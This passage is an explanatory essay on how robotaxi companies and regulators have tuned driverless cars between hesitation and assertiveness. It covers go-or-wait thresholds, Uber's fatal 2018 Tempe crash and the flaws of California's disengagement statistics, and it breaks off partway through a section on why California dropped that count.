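# Robotaxis as a precedent for whether AI agents will be pushed toward caution and judgment

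## How a driverless car decides whether to go or wait

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers under the control of an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human. Usually nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Amazon owns a smaller rival called Zoox, and Tesla is also developing robotaxis. General Motors owned another robotaxi company, Cruise, but shut the business down in December 2024.

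Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009. Since then, crashes, complaints about blocked traffic, permit decisions, recalls and investors have all affected how readily the cars stop, yield and go. This record has some relevance to AI agents, which are general-purpose AI models that take actions such as editing files or making purchases over many steps. Their developers also have to decide when a system should act and when it should hold back, and they have a much shorter history to learn from.

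### From sensors to steering

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 text of its rules for driverless cars, includes steering, speed control, watching the road, planning maneuvers and signaling in the driving task. It excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination.

Many systems split this task into a chain of subsystems. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), lists five: localization, perception, behavior prediction, planning and actuation. Localization works out where the car is, often by comparing sensor data with a detailed digital map. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. For an oncoming car near an intersection, it might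 estimate a 90 percent chance of going straight and a 10 percent chance of turning. Planning picks a path and a speed based on those forecasts, and actuation converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Errors in one subsystem affect the ones after it, so even a sound planner will choose a bad path if it receives a bad forecast.

Other companies use a "pure end-to-end" design, in which one machine-learning model turns sensor data into driving commands, and some combine the two approaches. An end-to-end system may have no identifiable step at which it decides whether to go. It can still go or wait at the wrong moment, so the rest of this discussion applies to it too.

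Every robotaxi in a company's fleet runs more or less the same software, so in a sense, as Walker Smith and Wansley put it, they all have the same driver. A change that makes one car hesitate at left turns makes hundreds or thousands hesitate, which is one reason cities and regulators notice.

Engineers make some go-or-wait decisions before the car leaves the depot, when they define its operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and road types in which an automated driving system is approved to work. Most American systems run only inside mapped boundaries in a small number of warm-weather cities, although robotaxis also operate in Beijing, where it snows. A vehicle can also end up outside its domain during a trip because conditions change. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of a driverless truck that may have to stop if police direct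 it off its freeway route and onto one outside its domain.

### What the car does when unsure

When a driverless car is uncertain, its mildest response is to slow down, which gives its sensors more time to collect data and leaves more room to brake. If it is still uncertain, it can request remote assistance from staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path but do not steer it directly.

This help takes several forms. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes one in which the operator sets waypoints on a map, and the car checks the proposed path and plans its own trajectory along it. In another, the operator corrects what the car perceives, for instance by marking a phantom object as a false detection so that the trip can continue. Either way, the onboard software still does the lower-level driving, according to *Teleoperation Operational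 Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). California's rules distinguish such assistants from remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, adds that remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while assistants need only a valid driver's license.

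Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that its staff could not control a car remotely and that the cars did not depend on them for anything safety-critical or urgent. A gap in oncoming traffic lasts a few seconds, which is too short to consult anyone, so the software has to decide alone whether to go. Remote help is better suited to a car that has stopped and cannot find a way to proceed. Such cases used to be common. In late 2023, Cruise's cars needed assistance every four to five miles.

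The last resort is a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This usually means pulling over, but a car that stops in a traffic lane because its software has failed may also be in a minimal risk condition.

Stopping is not always safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which stopped cars caused problems. In many of them, police or firefighters had to contact the remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. Pulling over can also do harm, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian beneath it in October 2023.

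### Two errors and a threshold

A driverless car that goes when it should wait can end up in a crash. If it waits when it should go, it can block a lane, delay an ambulance, get hit from behind or make a passenger late.

An illustrative example shows how the two errors are connected. A car wants to make an unprotected left turn, which is a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Let *p* be the probability that turning now leads to a collision, *C* the cost of the collision and *W* the cost of waiting for the next gap. The car should go only if

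*p* × *C* < *W*, or equivalently *p* < *W* / *C*.

Suppose a crash costs $500,000 and a wait costs $0.50. The car should then go only if the chance of a crash is no higher than 0.50 / 500,000, or one in a million. If angry drivers are lined up behind the car and the cost of blocking the lane is set at $5, the threshold rises tenfold to one in a hundred thousand, and the car should accept gaps it would have refused before. If the company would also lose its permit after a crash, bringing the total cost to $50 million, the threshold for a $0.50 wait would fall to one in a hundred million.

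These numbers are invented, and the rule is simplified. A real planner compares many paths and speeds, and waiting also carries some collision risk. But the rule separates two things that people often confuse when they call a car "careful."

Caution is how sure a system must be that an action is safe before it acts. In the example it is the threshold. Judgment is how well the system tells situations where it should act from those where it should wait, ask or stop. Here that means how well its estimates of *p* sort safe gaps from unsafe ones. (Capability is a different matter again: how well the car carries out the turn once turning is right.) Suppose a fleet meets a million gaps, nearly all of them safe, and compare three versions of its software, again with invented numbers:

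| Software | Safe gaps refused | Crashes | Total cost at $0.50 a wait | Total cost at $5 a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 400,000 | 1 | $700,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Loose threshold | 200,000 | 2 | $1,100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Better judgment | 100,000 | 1 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |

Going from the loose threshold to the strict one prevents one crash but adds 200,000 waits. The strict version is cheaper if each wait costs $0.50, but the loose one is cheaper if each wait costs $5. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The version with better judgment has fewer needless waits than either and no more crashes than the strict one, so it costs the least in both cases.

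From the street, it is hard to tell a looser threshold for going from better judgment. Waymo's later turn to more assertive driving, for example, could have come from either or both, and complaints about stalled cars would fall in every case. Telling them apart requires knowing both how often the cars go when they should wait and how often they wait when they should go, measured over the same period in similar traffic.

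### A left turn that went wrong

A 2022 crash involved both kinds of response. Cruise described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On June 3, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn as another car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other driver went straight instead and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

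Braking was the cautious choice, but the car had wrongly predicted the other driver's path and stopped in it. The police report put most of the fault on the other driver, who was speeding. Cruise argued that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two bad options, given what it could predict at the time. Cruise's cars had made more than 123,560 such turns without a driver, and the company knew of only one such incident. That is roughly eight per million turns, although a rate based on one incident is unreliable.

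Cruise first switched off unprotected left turns across the fleet and shrank its operating area. In terms of the example, it set the threshold for a whole class of turns to zero, which prevents every crash of that kind but also gives up every safe turn. On July 6 it released software with better prediction, then gradually brought the turns back. According to Cruise's own analysis, the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. If so, the update improved the car's judgment, while the ban on left turns was only a temporary measure. In August the company filed the update as a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect, covering 80 driving systems. Walker Smith, in CNN Business' *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, gave Cruise credit for treating a routine-looking software change as a recall.

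### The freezing robot

A planner can hesitate too much even when its threshold is set well. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem" in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

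*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better forecasts of where pedestrians will walk would not keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Researchers had usually blamed uncertainty, because a forecast of a pedestrian's position grows vaguer with each second, and soon the region the pedestrian might occupy covers the whole floor. But the problem remains even if the planner knows every person's future track exactly and treats those tracks as fixed. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected total of length plus collision penalties. As more people enter the same floor space, their tracks fill it, and this total rises without limit for even the best remaining path. Uncertainty about the tracks makes the problem worse.

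The flaw is assuming that other people's movements do not depend on the robot's. People in a crowd make room for each other. A planner that ignores this looks only for gaps that already exist, and in a dense crowd there may be none until someone starts to move.

Trautman rejected the alternative of assuming that everyone will give way, since it would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. His method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths together. For each pair of walkers at each moment, it multiplies the probability of a joint future by a factor of the form 1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. When the two are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. At zero distance with α at 0.99, it drops to 0.01, so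 futures in which two people collide get almost no weight. The method therefore favors futures in which everybody bends their path a little. If somebody isn't making room, the accumulating observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. At crowd densities approaching one person per square meter, the fullest version of the method did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one case, a robot that did not account for people making room for it swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall. The better model of other people made the robot more fluent without making it more dangerous, as an improvement in judgment should.

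It is less clear how far this applies to cars. Lanes and right-of-way rules settle many encounters that pedestrians have to negotiate, and a robot at walking pace has more time to notice that someone is not yielding than a car at 40 miles per hour. Still, many automated driving systems have a design similar to the one at fault. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes nearly all navigation research in human crowds before 2010 as "predict-then-act," and a car that perceives, predicts and then plans in strict order has the same weakness unless its forecasts account for its own next move. Merging is a natural place to look for this weakness. *Regulating Robotaxis* describes a ride one of its two authors took in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room.

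### Who can apply pressure

In the United States, several bodies can change the consequences a robotaxi company faces when its car crashes or waits. A 1966 law lets NHTSA investigate vehicles, seek recalls and set safety standards. The agency has not written performance standards for automated driving and relies mainly on investigations and recalls. Walker Smith and Wansley write that it usually opens an investigation, exchanges data and negotiates with the company, and the company then declares a defect and changes its software, sometimes over the air. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes, though in 2025 it exempted some that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. Blocking a fire engine without touching anything does not count as a crash, so companies do not have to report it under this rule.

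States control access to their roads, and their requirements vary widely. Arizona asks companies for a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that their cars meet certain requirements, including the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles at each phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough.

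The same rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. The DMV has used its permit power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Companies must now also report hard braking and immobilized cars, so the regulator can compare data on hesitation with data on crashes.

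To carry paying passengers in California, a robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan and, after approval, data on every trip. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change those requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). After the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit in 2023, the CPUC suspended the company's passenger permit too.

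Courts award damages for injuries after they happen, and California has required companies to show that they can pay a $5 million judgment before they get any DMV permit. Customers mostly give companies a reason not to wait too long. In late 2025 Waymo had 22 percent of the app-based ride market for trips within San Francisco, where its riders could just as easily open Uber or Lyft. A passenger whose car has let several gaps in traffic go by at an intersection has a reason to switch next time.

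## Timid test cars and Uber's fatal crash, 2009 to 2018

Google's early test cars could be too cautious. In a 2009 test, one could not get through a four-way stop because its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a 2015 New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, describes this test and two incidents from a ride its reporters took. The car swerved sharply around a badly parked car in case it pulled out. It also jerked to the right near a red light because an oncoming driver was approaching the light too fast, though that driver stopped in plenty of time.

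Other drivers also ran into the cars. On August 20, 2015, a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Its safety driver also braked, and a sedan hit the car from behind. Google said the software alone might have braked less hard and left the sedan more room. By then, drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor crashes, according to Fortune (2015).

A University of Michigan study found that driverless cars crashed twice as often as ordinary ones, though they were never at fault. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reported that Google's cars accounted for most of the crashes, with 17 in 2 million miles. The real difference was probably smaller, because California required companies to report every crash, while ordinary drivers often don't report a bump at 4 miles per hour, the speed of one of Google's collisions. Brandon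 Schoettle, who co-wrote the study, thought driverless cars might be getting rear-ended because they reacted quickly and braked when the driver behind didn't expect it.

Engineers at the time saw caution as a drawback they had to accept to avoid a front-page crash. Raj Rajkumar, who helped run a self-driving lab for General Motors and Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to Insurance Journal. His lab's Cadillac had failed to merge onto a busy highway near Washington. Its sensors detected all the traffic, but the software could not assume that anyone would make room. Trautman described the same problem in crowds.

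Many of them also thought the cars had become too careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be," and its principal engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, compared them to "a cautious student driver or a grandma." In November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped one of the cars for holding up traffic at 24 miles per hour in a 35-mile-per-hour zone.

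Google responded by programming its cars to drive more like people, for instance by inching forward at four-way stops. Inching forward signals to other drivers that the car is about to go and lets it check whether they yield before it crosses, so the change did more than loosen the threshold for going.

The cars' software could also be wrong about when other drivers would yield. In February 2016, a Google Lexus in Mountain View was preparing to turn right when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It moved left within its wide lane at 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus passing at 15. The software had predicted that the bus would yield, and the test driver thought so too, according to DW. Nobody was hurt. Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility," according to Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*.

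Google then changed its software so that its cars were less likely to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield, according to IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident*. If buses yield less often than cars, the change improved the software's judgment. It also made Google's cars wait for some buses that would have let them in.

### A formula for "careful enough"

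In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance and self-driving company, tried to define how careful a car has to be. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars," a 2017 paper from Mobileye, argued that test miles could not show that a self-driving car was safe enough. Human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and the paper assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. A rule against all crashes wouldn't work either, because a car boxed in on a highway can't avoid a neighboring car that swerves into it.

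RSS therefore requires that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. The authors took this idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care in acts that could harm others. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, among them "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken." For the first of these, the minimum safe distance *d* between two cars traveling in the same direction is

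*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will apply afterward.
- *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

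The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For two cars at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), with illustrative values of half a second for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters.

If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at rate *b* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead unless that car reverses or brakes harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to prove that the rule prevents collisions in the same lengthwise direction.

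The proof depends on *B*, which the rear car cannot measure. The safest assumption is a very high value, but then the last term vanishes and the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the gap grows from 40 to 65 meters. If each car is 5 meters long, a lane would carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. The authors thought this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Other drivers would also cut into the gaps, as they tried to do in the Irish Times story when an insurance expert's Volvo kept a by-the-book distance on cruise control.

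Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected for the same reason to a lane-change rule that forbids affecting anyone else's movement. A car following that rule would be careful, but it would block traffic while it waited for a large enough gap. They wanted regulators to set values such as *B*, which would make the level of caution a public decision. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving, and says the line's position depends on what a society accepts.

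The formula takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. The paper deals with sensing errors separately, mainly through redundant sensors. A rule for following distance cannot help much if the software is wrong about what is in front of the car, and an error of that kind contributed to a death in 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. An automated driving system was controlling it, with an operator in the driver's seat.

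The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
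|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along that lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
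| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions and usually treated her as a new, stationary object, although she had been crossing the road the whole time. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as a car or cyclist normally would.

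The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

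When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for situations that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or for a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms that could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

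After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the crash. Braking could no longer prevent this one, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had slowed from about 45 only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

In terms of the earlier left-turn example, Uber had adjusted a threshold to make up for poor judgment. This reduced needless braking but risked not braking for a person. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but it found that Uber had made testing on public roads riskier by designing the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

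The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

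The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up with 1 second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

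The NTSB blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for several contributing factors, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In autumn 2017 the unit had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

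### Smoother rides and more miles

The evidence about passenger comfort and demonstrations for executives comes from leaked documents and employees who spoke to reporters; the NTSB's findings mention neither topic. In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. They said leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth ride planned for around April 2018.

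By November 2017, Uber was tracking the miles its self-driving cars drove between "bad experiences," which included harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. That month, a product document set a target of no more than one bad experience per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers wrote in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency maneuvers.

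The email gave safety as the reason. Sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers, and the engineers expected the operator to handle real threats. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that comfort was the motive, and false alarms were a real problem. The article also said emergency braking was switched off altogether, but the NTSB later found the narrower rule described above.

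*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post by Brad Templeton on his blog 4brad, argued that a company with good safety drivers could get away with tuning a car to ignore more possible hazards. By then, though, each Uber car had only one safety driver.

The evidence that Uber wanted more miles is firmer. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more test vehicles, although it added that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's logging work. CityLab (2018) reported that Uber had switched much of its fleet from carrying passengers to "accumulating miles" and collecting data. The fleet had reached one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December.

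Wakabayshi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that Uber was also struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per human intervention. Uber later said in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." An operator who knows that managers are counting interventions may be slow to take control.

Days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior managers about frequent accidents. According to Fortune (2018), he wrote in an email that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, but it included only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller also blamed operators. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's cars in 25 of the 37. Such a record gave little indication of how the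 car would respond to someone crossing in front of it, though it could look reassuring, much as Google's did.

### Uber's changes and the sale

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. After Business Insider's investigation, Khosrowshahi told employees that "we have screwed up," according to the publication's article *'We have screwed up'*.

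Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. The NTSB described many changes. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that the Volvo's built-in system could stay on. It put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a separate safety department.

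In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. These results suggest better judgment, but Uber had checked for false alarms only at speeds up to 25 miles per hour, and the Tempe car had been going about 45.

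The unit still fell behind its rivals. In 2020 one of its managers wrote to Khosrowshahi that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers," according to a report in The Information that Slashdot summarized. That December Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Some commentators later argued that Uber lost its self-driving business because of poor safety, though the manager had mainly complained that the car still drove badly.

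## Disengagement counts as a measure of safety, 2014 to 2026

Uber counted interventions for its own managers. California required every company that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report a similar count, the number of disengagements, and published the reports. A disengagement happens when automated driving stops during a test and a human takes over.

California issued its first rules for testing self-driving cars in 2014. A $150 permit covered ten cars and twenty drivers for a year, according to Autoblog (2014). Each permit holder had to report annually how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged. The press and the companies soon ranked all the permit holders by miles per disengagement.

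Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from about 5,600 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018. Waymo (2019) presented this as a halving of its disengagement rate and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car does its job. For 2019, Lampinen, writing in Automotive World, gave rates of 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise, or roughly one every 13,200 and 12,200 miles. For 2020, The Robot Report listed 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise. Cruise reached nearly 96,000 miles in 2022, against about 17,000 for Waymo, but California suspended Cruise's permits the next year.

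The reported rates had more decimal places than the data justified. The 2019 rates work out to about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, and the difference between the two rates is small enough that chance alone could easily produce it. Cruise's 2022 figure came from nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, a count of nine is consistent with a true average of about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement.

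### How the figure misled

The companies' control over what went into the count was a bigger problem than chance. They chose which miles to drive. Sherwood News pointed out that a company could drive easy miles in California and do its more complicated testing elsewhere. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, thought the measure was pushing companies to hold tests and demonstrations in easier settings, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

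Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. If it drives 100,000 miles, half of them downtown, it will have about 51 disengagements, or one every 1,960 miles. If only a tenth of the miles are downtown, the same car with the same software will have about 12, or one every 8,500 miles, which is more than four times as far between disengagements.

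A company could also stay out of the ranking. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reported that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California for six years in a row, so it had no figure to compare. The reports also covered only testing, so miles driven under a commercial deployment permit did not count. A bill from the 2023–2024 session, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, proposed to require disengagement reports for both testing and deployment.

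Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to report. The California DMV (2026) described the reports as covering takeovers due to technical failure "or other concerns," which is a broad category. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. When Cruise advertised its 2020 result, it specified "reportable" disengagements. The DMV later proposed to require reports regardless of what a simulation predicted, which suggests that some companies had replayed takeovers in simulation and left out those that turned out to be unnecessary.

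Help from remote staff did not count as a disengagement if the automated driving system stayed on. This partly explains how Cruise could report 96,000 miles per disengagement for 2022, even though its cars needed remote assistance every four to five miles in late 2023. The two numbers come from different years and different kinds of driving, but a reader of the disengagement ranking would not have expected remote assistance to be so frequent.

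The most harmful way to improve the figure was to have safety drivers take over less often. Safety drivers also decide how much risk to accept before taking the wheel. Suppose a cautious driver takes over ten times in 100,000 miles, and one of those takeovers prevents a crash. The company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement. With the same software, a driver who waits to be sure a takeover is needed might take over only four times. That raises the figure to 25,000, but this driver is more likely to react too late to prevent the crash.

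Vogt described a milder version of this. Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other drivers, and each of these takeovers looked like a software failure. Uber admitted that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives", which is better evidence that the danger was real, although Uber was describing internal targets and not the California ranking. There is little evidence that other companies held their drivers back from taking over.

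Even so, the ranking had a reasonable defense. Claims Journal (2020) called it a "selective snapshot" but also the only standardized measure available to the American public, and The Robot Report considered it the best information available. The companies were inconsistent. Waymo, which had promoted its 2018 result, later wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. Cruise criticized the measure but also advertised its own score.

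Campaigners were still using the ranking in 2026. Consumer Watchdog criticized Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology for a planned Uber robotaxi, because its miles per disengagement had dropped from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop alone doesn't show whether Nuro's software got worse or the company moved to harder streets, started testing a new car or told its drivers to be more careful.

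### How many miles would prove safety

Counting deaths would avoid most of these problems, since nobody can redefine a death as routine. But deaths are rare, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles without a death self-driving cars would need to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

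Let *r* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If each mile is independent of the others, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*).

Now suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that *r* is 0.0000000109. They might still drive a long way without a death through luck. To be 95 percent confident that luck is not the explanation, *n* has to be large enough that such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

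e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and would have needed 190 years at that pace.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Nobody dies. After a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.
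- The death rate stays constant. In practice companies keep changing their software, which restarts the count, as Mobileye's researchers had warned.
- Deaths are independent. Because a fleet shares its software, one bad update could cause several crashes at once.
- The miles are comparable. The human rate includes highways, snow, old cars and drunk drivers, while a robotaxi fleet may drive only on mapped streets in a warm city.

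The test is also easy to fail. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of causing none. A fleet that passes has shown only that it is no worse than the average driver.

Companies and regulators look for substitutes because, by the same formula, an event a hundred times as common as a death can be measured in a hundredth of the miles. Waymo's published safety research, which by July 2026 covered more than 220 million driverless miles according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), therefore concentrates on injuries. No company had driven nearly that far in 2014. Disengagements happened every few hundred or few thousand miles, so they produced usable numbers within a year. But the reports did not reveal how many of those takeovers had prevented a crash, so the counts were weak evidence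 about safety.

### Why California dropped the count

In April 2025 the California DMV planned to keep disengagement reports and tighten the reporting rules. Companies would have had to file monthly, use standard categories and include every takeover except those that were part of a planned test or happened at the boundary of the approved area. The department said it used the reports to discuss problems with companies and to assess applications for driverless testing.

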